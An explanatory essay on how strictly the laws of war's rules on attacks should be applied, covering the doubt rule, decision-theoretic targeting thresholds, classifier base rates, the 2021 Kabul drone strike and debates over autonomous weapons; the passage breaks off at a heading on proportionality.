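# Does Strict Rule-Following Help or Hurt in Applying the Laws of War?

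## The rules on attacks and what it means to follow them strictly

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the laws of war or the law of armed conflict, governs the conduct of war. It binds both sides, whichever started the fighting. It covers the treatment of prisoners and the wounded, the choice of weapons, and the people and places that armies may attack. Some of its rules on attacks are fixed prohibitions, such as the ban on aiming at civilians, which applies whatever the military gain. Others call for judgment, such as the ban on attacks that would do "excessive" harm to civilians nearby. Lawyers disagree about how strictly to read both kinds of rule. The disagreement has more practical consequences as armies turn the law into checklists, numerical limits and software, which apply the same wording to every case.

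In the nineteenth century, many Europeans accepted the Prussian doctrine of *Kriegsraison*, under which an army could do whatever victory required. According to JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL's Proportionality Rule* (2025), that included bombing civilians, whom the doctrine treated as equivalent to enemy soldiers. The rule against excessive civilian harm developed slowly in response to the carpet bombing of the two world wars. States wrote it into a treaty in 1977, in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions.

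### What the treaty requires

Articles 48, 50, 51, 52 and 57 of *Additional Protocol I of 1977* (International Committee of the Red Cross [ICRC], 1977) contain most of the law on attacks. Article 49 defines an attack as an act of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence, so a unit that returns fire from a trench is attacking in the legal sense.

Article 48 states the basic duty, which lawyers call distinction. Warring sides must always tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and must direct their operations only against military objectives.

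Article 50 defines a civilian as anyone who does not belong to the armed forces or to certain other fighting groups. Under its doubt rule, a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt, but the article does not specify how much doubt is needed. A civilian population keeps its civilian character even when fighters mix with it.

Article 51 prohibits making civilians the object of attack. They lose this protection only "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". The article also bans indiscriminate attacks, meaning those that strike military objectives and civilians without distinction. One example is a bombardment that treats several clearly separate military targets in a town as one. Another is an attack whose expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated", the test known as proportionality. The article also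 prohibits reprisals against civilians and the use of civilians to shield military operations. If one side violates these prohibitions, the other must still meet all its legal obligations to civilians.

Article 52 defines and protects civilian objects, as Articles 50 and 51 do civilians. An object is a military objective only if it both makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction or capture would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A bridge may therefore be a lawful target when a tank column needs it, but not a month later, when the front has moved. If there is doubt about whether the enemy is using a house, a school or a place of worship for military action, the attacker must presume that it is not.

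Article 57 requires precautions. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it, and must refrain from an attack that would fail the proportionality test. If it becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that the harm would be excessive, the attack must stop. The attacker must give effective advance warning to civilians whom the attack may affect, "unless circumstances do not permit". Where several targets would bring a similar advantage, the attacker must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

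The Protocol binds the states that have ratified it, of which there were 175 as of June 2025, according to the encyclopedia entry *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it in December 1977 but never ratified it. Israel, India and Turkey have not signed. Customary law, which grows out of the settled practice of states, still binds these states even if they have not signed a treaty. According to a 1995 military law handbook edited by Dieter Fleck and quoted by Human Rights Watch, the Protocol's articles on indiscriminate warfare "merely codify pre-existing customary law". The United States accepts many of the Protocol's rules as customary law.

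The Protocol deals mainly with wars between states. Customary law tends to extend general principles further than detailed rules. In 1995 the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that the "general essence" of IHL's rules, but not all their detailed regulation, had come to apply in internal conflicts too (quoted in Cohen 2008, *Rules and Standards in the Application of International Humanitarian Law*). IHL's duties fall on individuals as well as states. Blum (2010) explains in *The Laws of War and the "Lesser Evil"* that international criminal law makes grave breaches of IHL war crimes, for which a court can punish an individual soldier or commander.

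### Rules and standards

Legal theorists call a norm a rule when its content is settled before anyone acts, so that applying it needs only a finding of fact. A standard gets its content when someone applies it to a case. Cohen notes that the difference lies in who makes the decision and when, not in how complicated the norm is. The 1949 convention on prisoners of war contains a very pure rule, which requires a captor to advance each prisoner a monthly sum, from eight Swiss francs for those below sergeant to seventy-five for a general. A paymaster needs to know only the prisoner's rank to apply it, but nobody can look up what counts as "excessive" in the same way.

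Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argues that rules usually take more effort to create, while standards take more effort to interpret and apply, both for the person deciding how to act and for the court that judges the act afterwards. People are also more likely to obey a norm when they can easily find out what it requires. The drafters of 1977 were able to finish their text by using the word "excessive," but they left every later commander and court to work out what it requires. The ban on aiming at civilians leaves them much less to work out. Kaplow treats a norm's level of detail as a separate matter, so a no-strike list, the database of hospitals, schools and other protected places that an army may not hit without special review, can run to thousands of entries and still be a rule, while a phrase as short as "take constant care" is a standard.

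Even a rule can leave room for doubt. The usual example comes from the British legal philosopher Hart (1958), who imagined a rule forbidding vehicles in a public park in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*. An ordinary car falls within what Hart called the rule's core. Bicycles, roller skates and toy cars fall in its "penumbra", where the wording does not settle the answer and a judge has to consider what the law ought to be. The American jurist Lon Fuller replied the same year with a harder case, in which a group of patriots wants to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. Fuller thought nobody could tell whether the rule covered the truck without asking what the rule was for.

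Schauer's *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008) reviewed the exchange fifty years later and found that Fuller had proved something slightly different. The example works only because a truck is plainly a vehicle. If the veterans had wanted to plant a bed of poppies, no one would have thought of the rule. Words therefore have meaning apart from the purpose behind them, and sometimes that meaning leads to a foolish result. Schauer prefers another of Fuller's examples, in which a railway station bans sleeping to stop people from living there, and a passenger nods off while waiting for a late train. The passenger is plainly asleep, so arguing about definitions would not avoid the foolish result.

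Schauer also distinguishes two problems that lawyers often conflate, vagueness and open texture. Some norms are vague throughout, like Montana's old requirement that drivers keep to a "reasonable and prudent" speed. "Excessive" and "feasible" are vague in this way. Open texture, a term from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, is the possibility that even a precise word will become vague when applied to something nobody imagined. J. L. Austin's example was a goldfinch that meets every known criterion for being a goldfinch and then explodes. Similarly, the drafters of 1977 had no reason to consider whether a villager takes a "direct part in hostilities" by photographing a passing tank with a phone that forwards the tank's position to the artillery.

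In other cases the wording is clear but the result is still bad, because the rule covers too much or too little. Blum's example of a rule that covers too much is the absolute ban on poison gas, which extends to a gas that would only put enemy soldiers to sleep, even where the lawful alternative is to kill them. Article 56 of the Protocol is an example of a rule that covers too little. It gives special protection to works whose destruction could release "dangerous forces", namely dams, dykes and nuclear power stations. A chemical plant full of toxic gas is not on the list, though a strike on it might kill as many people downwind, so an attacker has to apply the general tests instead.

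The articles on attacks mix both forms, often within one sentence:

| Norm | Fixed in advance | Left to judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on attacking civilians (Art. 51) | No one may target them, whatever the gain | Whether a given civilian is taking a "direct part in hostilities" |
| Ban on reprisals against civilians (Art. 51) | No exception, even in answer to enemy crimes | Very little |
| Doubt rule (Arts. 50 and 52) | The answer in case of doubt: civilian | How much doubt is enough |
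| Military objectives (Art. 52) | Nothing else is a lawful target | What counts as an "effective contribution" and a "definite" advantage |
| Proportionality (Arts. 51 and 57) | An attack that fails the test may not go ahead | What harm is "excessive" |
| Verification and choice of means (Art. 57) | The duty attaches to every attack | What is "feasible" |
| Warning (Art. 57) | It must be effective and come beforehand | Whether circumstances permit one |

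Readers also disagree about what the words mean. Schauer points out that plain meaning is plain to some community of speakers, which may be a profession. The laws of war have at least two such communities. Luban (2013), in *Military Necessity and the Cultures of Military Law*, describes systematic disagreement about what particular norms mean between military lawyers, who start from military necessity, and humanitarian lawyers, who start from human dignity and human rights. Military lawyers might take a "feasible" precaution to be whatever a unit can do without weakening its attack, while humanitarian lawyers might take it to be whatever the unit can physically do to spare civilians, and both would call their reading faithful to the text.

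### The reasonable commander

A standard gets its specific meaning when someone applies it, and a court may do that years after the commander had to decide whether to attack. The treaty's wording accounts for this. The proportionality test concerns harm that "may be expected" and advantage "anticipated", and the precautions required are those that were feasible. Lawyers summarize this as the "reasonable commander" standard, which compares a targeting decision with what a reasonable commander would have decided on the information available at the time.

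The number of deaths alone therefore cannot settle whether an attack was lawful. Suppose two commanders each bomb a warehouse and kill a family sheltering in the cellar. One had watched the building for two days and had good reason to think it was empty, while the other had a report of children inside and did not read it. Their legal positions differ even though the attacks killed the same number of people. Likewise, an attack that anyone could have expected to kill fifty people for a trivial gain is unlawful even if the bomb fails to explode.

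The test is what a reasonable person in that post would have concluded, so sincerity is not enough. Ignorance is not a safe defence either, because Article 57 requires the planner to do everything feasible to find out the facts. The test still leaves a good deal of room for judgment, since two reasonable commanders can disagree on the same facts and the law may accept both decisions.

### Three meanings of strict compliance

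Strict compliance with these norms can mean three things. The first is literalism, which means applying the words of a norm, or a coded stand-in for them, to every case without asking whether this serves the norm's purpose.

Following the rules strictly can also mean never breaking them, even when a breach seems likely to do more good than harm. IHL is strict in this sense by design. Blum describes it as a closed system, in which states cannot plead the general excuses, such as necessity and duress, that are available elsewhere in international law. A commander cannot plead military necessity, because the drafters already weighed it when they wrote the rules. Nor can a commander plead that the breach saved lives. In 2005 a US military court convicted an army captain for shooting a wounded Iraqi fighter and rejected the claim that it was a mercy killing.

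In the remaining sense, an army complies strictly when it uses all the force the rules allow and no more. The Protocol does not require it to use that much force, and some writers argue that it should often use less out of mercy.

An Israeli case shows how these can diverge. During the second Intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000, soldiers who came to arrest a suspect in the West Bank sometimes asked a neighbour to go to the door and call on the people inside to come out. An army directive of November 2002 named this the Early Warning Procedure. By Blum's account, the directive forbade coercion and excluded women, children, the elderly and the disabled. It also barred soldiers from asking a neighbour whose life the task was likely to endanger, and from using the procedure where another method would work equally well. Human rights groups challenged the procedure before Israel's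 High Court of Justice. The army replied that it had used the procedure in hundreds of cases without complaint and that one resident had died, shot by a suspect who mistook him for an Israeli officer. It argued that the procedure fulfilled the duty to take every precaution for civilians.

Read literally, the law did not clearly condemn the practice. A neighbour's knock is an advance warning and arguably a feasible precaution. The law forbids coercing civilians or using them as shields, so soldiers could not force a neighbour to go, but the court found the law less clear about a neighbour who agreed. It settled that question by relying on the law's purposes. An occupying army must not use the population for its military needs and must keep civilians away from the fighting. Consent also means little when a soldier asks a resident under occupation for help, and nobody can reliably judge the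 danger beforehand. In 2005 the court struck down the procedure altogether, with no exception for arrests in which it might have saved lives, so the ruling was strict even though it did not rest on a literal reading of the law.

An army could obey the ruling, use all the force the law still allowed, and leave the neighbours in more danger than before. Soldiers could still take a house by force, and if they had taken feasible precautions, harm to bystanders would be unlawful only if it was excessive in relation to the military advantage of the arrest. Blum observes that this test does not require comparing the harm with the lives that another method would have spared.

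Blum suspects that something of the kind happened, and compares the one death under the procedure with nineteen casualties in 2007 among people the army had not set out to arrest. The comparison is weak evidence because it has no count of arrests for either period, and the level of violence may have differed between them. The court also had to consider what happened before the directive, when, according to the petitioners, soldiers forced residents to search buildings for booby traps and to walk ahead of the troops.

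### Why fix the rules, and why not

That history is the core of the argument for fixed rules. Decisions about attacks fall to people who may be frightened, angry about a dead friend, or keen to finish the job with the least risk to themselves. If the rules allow an exception for good cases, these people will decide that their own case is good. Blum, who ultimately rejects the conclusion, acknowledges the worry that actors will read every exception as broadly as they can. They will also have to guess at the results of a military operation, which weather, faulty weapons and bad reports make hard to predict. A rule that doesn't let them weigh those results prevents errors in that calculation. Schauer makes the general point without reference to war. Refusing to let officials rewrite a rule whenever they think, perhaps wrongly, that they know better may mean accepting a bad result in a particular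 case. The argument is about people. A checklist or a program feels no fear or anger, though those who write it and supply its data have interests of their own.

One argument against strict rule-following is that drafters cannot foresee every case. If Waismann was right about open texture, better drafting will reduce this problem but never remove it. In war, a rule that gives the wrong result can do serious harm. Blum holds that in many cases the laws of war demand "an excessive sacrifice of lives", and proposes a narrow defence against criminal liability. It would cover a person who broke a rule to reduce harm to people other than their own compatriots, who could reasonably expect the act to achieve that directly, and who had no less harmful way of doing so. Blum responds to the worry about abuse by arguing that IHL already relies on elastic words and permits the foreseen killing of some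 civilians, so the danger exists with or without the new defence. The response to the worry about guesswork is that rule-breakers would bear the risk themselves, since anyone who calculated wrongly would face trial.

This last answer depends on someone examining the decision afterwards, which is least certain when an army investigates itself. It also works better for some acts than for others. Blum concedes that torture is easier to hide than a bombing, and that an exception for it is more open to abuse. The dispute therefore depends largely on how often justified exceptions arise compared with false claims, and on how likely false claims are to be discovered. Blum treats it as an empirical question whether civilians would fare better if some of IHL's rules became standards, or some of its standards became rules.

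## Deciding whether a person or building is civilian when in doubt

The doubt rule does not specify how much doubt obliges an attacker to treat a person or building as civilian. Armies and scholars have set different thresholds, and anyone who writes targeting software has to express the threshold as a number.

### The text and its drafters

Under Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I, a person whose status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 52(3) covers objects "normally dedicated to civilian purposes", such as houses and schools. If there is doubt whether such an object "is being used to make an effective contribution to military action", then "it shall be presumed not to be so used". An attack on such a building can kill many people. UN experts writing for OHCHR (2026), the UN human rights office, reported that at least 168 people died at a girls' school in Minab,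 Iran, on 28 February 2026.

Nasu and Watts (2023), law professors at the US Military Academy, point out in *2023 DoD Manual Revision* that Article 52(3) covers only doubt about an object's use. It does not cover telephone exchanges or trucks, which both soldiers and civilians use, or a house that the enemy might be planning to occupy. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, consider it self-evident that doubt can rule out an attack on those objects too.

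The delegates who negotiated the Protocol rejected two proposals that would have specified how much doubt was enough to presume that a person was civilian. Australia proposed that a person should count as civilian "until his status is otherwise established". Belgium and the United Kingdom wanted the protection to last until there were "reasonable grounds for supposing that he is about to commit a hostile act". The conference also rejected an exception for buildings in "contact zones", where the two armies face each other, although the American delegation argued that nobody could expect a soldier under fire to presume that a doubtful building was civilian.

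The delegates changed one word in the article on persons, replacing "presumed" with "considered" to avoid a clash with the separate presumption that a captured fighter is a prisoner of war. Nasu and Watts conclude that the drafters wanted something less formal than a legal presumption, with no burden of proof on the soldier. Bothe, Partsch and Solf, three lawyers who attended the conference, wrote in their commentary that the change did not affect the meaning. The recorded reason for the change fits the commentary's view slightly better, but neither word specifies how much doubt triggers the rule.

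### How the Red Cross and the armies read it

The Red Cross accepts that an attack may be lawful even when some doubt remains. In its 2005 study of customary law, which Schmitt and Schauss quote, it calls for a careful assessment of whether there are "sufficient indications to warrant an attack", and adds that nobody may automatically attack "anyone who might appear dubious". In its 2009 guidance on civilians who join the fighting, it calls for as much certainty as an attacker can reasonably achieve in the circumstances, which depends on the available intelligence, the urgency, and the harm that a mistake would do to the attacker's own troops or to protected people.

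In statements attached to their ratifications, Britain and France declared that the doubt rule does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops or preserve their military situation. The British manual adds that a person gets the benefit of the doubt only when there is "substantial doubt". Schmitt and Schauss observe that the reference to the troops' safety makes "substantial" depend partly on military factors, so the same doubt about a blurred figure on a screen might be enough to spare the person on a quiet day but not during an ambush. The UK government later replaced the manual's paragraph on objects with the wording of Article 52(3), which does not qualify "doubt". According to Nasu and Watts, Norway's manual calls for weighing the degree of doubt against the consequences of not attacking.

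The United States has reversed its position on presuming civilian status. When the Pentagon first published its Law of War Manual in 2015, its lawyers denied that customary law contained any such presumption. They argued that a presumption could require more certainty than is possible in war and could give an advantage to defenders who hide among civilians. They accepted, however, that commanders could not attack on the basis of speculation. Academics and members of Congress criticized the passage for years, and in July 2023 the Pentagon rewrote it. Commanders now "must presume that persons or objects are protected" from attack unless the available information indicates otherwise.

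The new text still allows a good deal of doubt. *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (*American Journal of International Law*, 2024) explains that there is no "fixed standard of evidence or proof". A commander needs an honest and genuine belief that the target is military. A report that someone is a man of military age is too speculative to support that belief on its own. What counts as reasonable depends on the time available, the risk to civilians of a wrong decision, the risk to friendly forces and the advantage the attack would bring. Commanders who meet these conditions and take feasible precautions may attack "even if they have some doubt".

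Critics objected to the revision from a military perspective. Nasu and Watts found it broader than the treaty because it requires soldiers to start from the presumption even when they have no doubt. Dunlap (2023), in *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters*, warned that it could endanger both groups. In *Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status*, an article in the same series as Nasu and Watts's, a military lawyer argued that doubt "almost always exists in targeting operations", so a legal adviser who tells a commander to presume civilian status must also be able to say what degree of certainty overcomes the presumption, which the manual does not specify. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual*, likewise found that the changes created confusion about how to carry them out.

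The old and new wordings differ less than the argument over them suggests. Under either, a commander may attack on an honest reading of incomplete information but not on a guess. The new wording changes the starting point, which probably matters most where there is little information. This 2023 wording seems to be still in force, since the newest entries in Just Security's *Law of War Manual* collection in late November 2026 mention no later revision. There is more doubt about the staff who would put it into practice. In May 2026, The Intercept's *Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger* described a watchdog's finding that the Pentagon had not fully implemented any of its required measures against civilian harm. In July, the outlet's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* reported that the Pentagon's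 civilian protection centre had cut most of its staff while developing an AI assistant to speed up the work.

Some armies teach the rule as the treaty words it. In *Chapter 5 – Rules of Combat*, the Government of Canada tells its soldiers that if in doubt they must consider the person or object civilian and must not attack. The instruction is easy to remember, but it would forbid most attacks if soldiers took "doubt" to mean any doubt. Even a tank in enemy colours could be a wreck with refugees sheltering behind it. Schmitt and Schauss point out that no army has fought that way since the principle of distinction took shape. Soldiers given a rule they cannot follow have to decide for themselves how much of it to ignore, and each may decide differently.

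### A threshold that moves with the stakes

Once some doubt is acceptable, the question is how much, and a short piece of decision theory gives one answer. Let *p* be the probability that the person is a lawful target, *B* the value of a correct attack and *C* the cost of a wrong one. On average an attack gains *pB* and loses (1 − *p*)*C*. It does more good than harm if

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*

Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*B* + *C*) > *C*, and dividing by *B* + *C* gives the threshold:

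*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If a wrongful killing is as bad as a correct attack is good, the attacker needs to be more than 50% sure that the target is not civilian. The threshold rises to 80% if the killing is four times as bad, and to 95% if it is nineteen times as bad. It falls as the target becomes more valuable. If a correct attack does four times as much good as a wrongful killing does harm, being more than 20% sure is enough.

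The law sets no such number. Among legal writers, Schmitt and Schauss come closest, with an inequality in which the value of the desired effect times its probability must exceed the value of the unintended harm times its probability. They break the probability of the effect into three factors: the chance that the attacker has identified the target correctly, the chance that the weapon kills or destroys it, and the strength of the link between that loss and the effect the attacker wants. If the weapon is equally deadly to fighters and civilians, and the death is certain to bring the effect, their inequality reduces to the threshold above. A weaker link raises the threshold. For example, if an insurgent group would replace a dead leader at once half the time, killing the leader is worth only half of *B*. When *B* and *C* are equal, the attacker then needs to be 67% sure instead of 50%.

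They warn against using any of this to calculate an answer, since nobody can put a figure on the value of an attack. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) goes further and argues that judgments about a person's status cannot be turned into formulas or numbers. The formula still helps to show what an army has assumed. An army that fixes its threshold at 80% for every target has assumed, intentionally or not, that a wrongful death is always four times as bad as a correct attack is good.

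*B* is also easy to overestimate, because the derivation compares attacking now with never attacking. If a drone can watch the suspect for another hour, *B* should include only what the attacker would lose by waiting. That loss may be close to zero, which would push the threshold towards 100%. If an insurgent commander is asleep and will still be there at dawn, an officer who enters the full value of killing the commander sets the threshold far too low.

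A more serious problem with the formula is that it permits an attack on someone who is probably a civilian if the target is valuable enough. Schmitt and Schauss accept something close to this, writing that a highly valuable attack may be justified despite "a significant likelihood of misidentification", subject to the ban on speculation. The legal scholar Adil Haque, whose work they discuss, does not accept it. For every attack, he requires that the evidence that the person is a lawful target clearly outweigh the evidence that the person is protected, and that it be reliable enough to support a belief of any kind. Above that minimum, the standard rises as the danger from the suspect falls. If three armed men are about to attack a much larger group, a soldier may shoot at them on a reasonable belief that they are lawful targets. If they threaten a group of about their own size, the soldier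 must be reasonably confident, and if they pose no immediate threat to anyone, reasonably convinced.

Haque argues that killing an innocent person is worse than failing to stop someone who may kill one. Schmitt and Schauss object that this argument comes from moral philosophy, not the law. Geoffrey Corn, another American scholar, instead borrows from the law on police searches. On his scale, an attacker needs only reasonable suspicion to target enemy soldiers and their equipment, probable cause for objects normally used by civilians, and a preponderance of the evidence for civilians who have joined the fighting. Corn's scale is easier to teach than either of the others, but the attacker must first decide which category the target belongs to, and that is often what is in doubt.

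Haque's floor seems the better reading of the Protocol. The ban on attacking civilians has no exception for a large enough gain, and a commander who fires at a person who is 80% likely to be a civilian has not resolved the doubt in that person's favour in any ordinary sense. The drawback is that some dangerous people will escape.

### What a confidence score leaves out

A program can apply a fixed threshold to every case without tiring. But the number may not mean what its users think, even though it looks less vague than human judgment.

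In a hypothetical town district of 1,000 people, 20 are fighters. A classifier that judges each person from drone video is right 95% of the time for both fighters and civilians. It flags 19 of the 20 fighters, but also 49 of the 980 civilians. Of the 68 people it flags, 19 are fighters, so a flagged person has a 28% chance of being a fighter.

The low figure comes from the base rate, the share of fighters in the population. If the same classifier surveyed a camp where half of the 1,000 people were fighters, it would flag 475 fighters and 25 civilians, and a flagged person would be a fighter with probability 95%. An operator who sees "95%" cannot tell these situations apart. The number might be the share of test images the program got right, the share of fighters it catches, or the chance that this person is a fighter, and only the last belongs in the threshold formula. The same question arises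 for Lavender, the Israeli database that reportedly rated people in Gaza by their likely membership of armed groups.

Under the formula, the 28% probability would justify an attack only if the good done by a correct strike were more than about 2.6 times the harm done by a wrong one. The obvious remedy is to check again with a different kind of sensor. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, a philosophical defence of autonomous weapons, emphasises combining cameras with radar, microphones and thermal imaging, which "can greatly limit false targeting of civilian objects". If a second sensor of the same quality checks the 68 flagged people, and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, it will flag about 18 of the 19 fighters and only 2 or 3 of the 49 civilians, so the probability that a person flagged by both sensors is a fighter rises to 88%.

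How much a second sensor helps depends on whether its errors are independent of the first's. Errors are independent if a civilian whom one sensor misidentifies is no more likely than any other civilian to be misidentified by the next. In practice, whatever causes the first error often causes the second. A farmer with a long-handled hoe has the outline of a man with a rifle in both daylight video and thermal images. A fighter's brother who borrows the fighter's phone and sleeps in the same house will set off both a phone tracker and a camera pointed at the door. Two programs trained on the same wrongly labelled pictures will repeat the labels' mistakes, and an analyst who already knows the first result will tend to read the second as confirming it. Using different kinds of sensor helps with some errors, such as those due to fog, but not when the person's actual behaviour is misleading.

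| Check on the 1,000 people | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a fighter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| Second sensor, independent errors | about 18 | 2 or 3 | 88% |
| Second sensor repeats half of the false alarms | about 18 | 24 or 25 | 42% |
| Second sensor repeats every result | 19 | 49 | 28% |

An army that wrongly assumes independence will therefore believe it has 88% certainty when it has 42% or less. The 95% in the example may be too high or too low for a given system, since measured error rates vary with the sensor and the conditions. The arithmetic also applies to people, so a sentry who recognizes fighters 95% of the time would produce the same 49 false alarms in the same district.

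### The Kabul drone strike

American analysts made this kind of error on 29 August 2021, though no classifier made the decision. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber at Kabul airport had killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans, and intelligence reports warned of another attack that might involve a white Toyota Corolla, a very common car there. Drone crews followed one for about eight hours. They saw it stop at a building they linked to Islamic State, where men loaded the car with containers that the crews took for explosives. When the car pulled into a courtyard, they fired a missile. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organization and had been carrying water. The strike killed Ahmadi and nine others, seven of them children.

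The military at first defended the strike, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff called it "righteous". It admitted the mistake on 17 September, a week after *The New York Times* published an investigation that traced Ahmadi's day. The US Air Force's inspector general then reviewed the case and found no violation of the laws of war, attributing the mistake to confirmation bias, breakdowns in communication and errors in carrying out the strike. The review also found that a child was visible in the video about two minutes before the launch, though only to someone looking for one.

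Eight hours of surveillance produced many observations but few independent checks. Once the analysts suspected the car, the containers looked like bombs and an ordinary errand looked like a delivery. Each sighting seemed to confirm the last, just as a second sensor seems to confirm the first when it repeats the same mistakes.

A sliding threshold would not have helped much. *B*, the value of stopping a bomb at a crowded airport, was enormous, so the certainty required was low. If the commanders had weighed it ten times as heavily as the harm of a wrong strike, 10% would have been enough. The same fear also made the target seem important and the evidence seem strong. A literal doubt rule would have saved Ahmadi's family, but it would also have spared a real bomber whose car showed no clearer signs of a threat. A middle option was to assign an officer to argue that the car was innocent, which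 might have caught the error. The inspector general recommended something similar. According to *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual*, the 2023 US manual refers to practices that reduce the biases behind misidentification.

### Taking part, being wounded, giving up

A better camera might settle the factual doubts discussed so far. But some people's legal status depends on what they are doing, why, and when.

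A civilian loses protection only while taking a direct part in hostilities. Under the Red Cross's 2009 guidance, the act must be likely to harm one side's military operations or protected people, the harm must follow directly from it, and the person must be acting in support of one side against the other. Schmitt and Schauss give the example of someone digging a hole beside a road, who may be burying a bomb or doing roadworks. The Red Cross's 2025 paper describes a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. A thief who means to sell them is committing an ordinary crime and remains protected, but if the thief is supplying the enemy, the army may attack for as long as the act lasts, even though the two thefts could look identical on video.

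Lawyers disagree about which members of an armed group may be attacked at any time, and no sensor can settle that dispute. The Red Cross holds that only members with a continuous combat function may be. The United States, along with Schmitt and Schauss, holds that any member may be, except the group's medical and religious staff. An insurgent group's cook at home in bed is therefore a civilian under the first view and a target under the second. A programmer has to choose between these views before the software can classify anyone, and the system will then apply that choice to every cook with no sign that lawyers disagree.

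Wood accepts that lookouts, porters and people who direct mortar fire by phone are hard to detect, and suggests that a cautious program would treat them all as civilians until it had conclusive evidence. Other forms of taking part are easier to detect, and there is little doubt about a person who fires a rifle at soldiers. In a war without uniforms, Wood argues, distinction often requires soldiers to hold their fire until someone does something like this. This is close to applying the doubt rule literally, and a machine may be better able to do that than a frightened soldier, because an army can accept losing a drone that waits too long.

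Article 41 of the Protocol protects enemy soldiers who are *hors de combat*, or out of the fight, including those who clearly express an intention to surrender. Wood stresses that the word "clearly" makes it the surrendering person's responsibility to lay down arms, raise both hands or show a white flag, so soldiers do not have to guess at intentions. Wood maintains that machines can reliably recognize such gestures. The Red Cross replies that there is no agreed list of them. Belgium and France treat a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk. A soldier bending to put down a rifle can also look, to a sensor, much like one about to shoulder it. The two sides disagree about the law and about how well machines perform, which trials could measure.

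Wounded soldiers are even harder to classify, because an injury alone does not protect them. They must also be unable to defend themselves and not be fighting or trying to escape, and this can change within seconds. The article protects anyone who "should be recognized" as out of the fight, so it matters what the attacker is able to detect. Wood compares infantry clearing a trench, who can hear screams and see missing limbs, with a helicopter crew overhead, who cannot, so the infantry must meet a higher standard. By the same logic, an autonomous weapon with poor sensors would have to meet a lower standard than one with good sensors.

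That conclusion is sound for a pilot but awkward for a machine an army designs, since the army could lower its obligations by buying a cheaper camera. The duty to choose weapons that limit harm to civilians does not obviously prevent this, because wounded soldiers are not civilians. The Red Cross has a stronger objection. Large-scale use of weapons that cannot recognize surrender or helplessness, for example in swarms, might leave no survivors, and the law forbids conducting hostilities on that basis.

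### Whether distinction applies to weapons at all

Wood argues more broadly that critics of autonomous weapons apply the wrong test. The principle of distinction governs attacks and the people who carry them out. A rifle or a bomb cannot tell a soldier from a civilian, and nobody calls it unlawful for that reason. For Wood, the test is whether a commander may use a particular weapon in a particular place, given its known faults.

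Wood illustrates this with an enemy command centre in a city. Besides the officers, the building holds five to ten civilians, such as cleaners and secretaries, and Wood supposes that up to twenty civilian deaths would be proportionate. The attacker can drop a precision bomb, which will kill everyone inside and may damage the offices next door, or send in a small armed drone that recognizes uniforms well and weapons less well. The drone will kill the soldiers, and it will also kill three to five civilians because it will mistake some mops for rifles and some telephone receivers for pistols. The attacking commander knows all this beforehand.

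Wood argues that it makes no legal difference that the drone picks out the cleaner and shoots while the bomb kills the cleaner incidentally, though many readers will feel that this makes the drone worse in one respect. An attack is an act, and only people act, so the drone is carrying out a process that the commander started, as a guided missile does. With either weapon, the commander is attacking a command centre. Since the bomb would be lawful and the drone kills fewer civilians, the duty to minimize harm requires the commander to use the drone.

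The best available answer is in the Red Cross's 2025 paper, although it predates Wood's article and doesn't reply to it directly. The paper agrees that, in law, the machine decides nothing and the human user is responsible, but it differs on what counts as an attack. It treats each time the weapon selects and engages a particular person or object as a separate attack, which begins when the user switches the weapon on. The user must therefore make sure in advance that every possible strike would be lawful, whoever triggers it. On this view, the shot at the cleaner is an attack on the cleaner, because the commander knew that the drone would fire at people whose status was in doubt, and the doubt rule protects each of them individually.

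A comparison with human soldiers supports this. If an officer sent a squad into the building with orders to shoot anyone holding a long object, knowing that some would be cleaners with mops, few lawyers would call the dead cleaners incidental damage from an attack on a command centre. Wood could reply that soldiers, unlike drones, have duties of their own. But the officer who gave the order would also be at fault, and the drone's user is in the same position as that officer. The Red Cross acknowledges that views differ on where one attack ends and the next begins, so the point remains open.

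Wood's argument is strongest where the whole building is a lawful target. On a street, the drone can aim only at people, so its mistakes can't count as incidental harm from an attack on a command centre. Inside the building, the Red Cross's reading could forbid the drone and permit the bomb, even though the bomb kills more civilians. But a commander would have to accept that outcome only if the drone and the bomb were the only options. The cleaners and secretaries presumably go home at some point, and an attack that night might spare them all.

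## Weighing civilian harm against military advantage

Wood's command centre example assumes that up to twenty civilian deaths would be proportionate. No treaty contains that figure or a method for calculating it. The commander has only the Protocol's ban on harm that is "excessive" in relation to the "concrete and direct" military advantage, and must decide from those words whether the attack is proportionate.

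The ratio of civilians to fighters killed over a whole war cannot show whether any one attack was lawful. It averages attacks that killed only fighters with attacks that killed only civilians, and it counts every dead fighter as the same gain, whether a senior commander or a new recruit. Yet people often take proportionality to mean a comparison of death counts. In December 2023 Jonathan Conricus, an Israeli army spokesman, called a ratio of two Palestinian civilians killed for every Hamas fighter "tremendously positive". JURIST read the remark as a claim that such killing was proportionate, but allowed that Conricus may have meant the separate rule on self-defence between states.

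### What counts as harm

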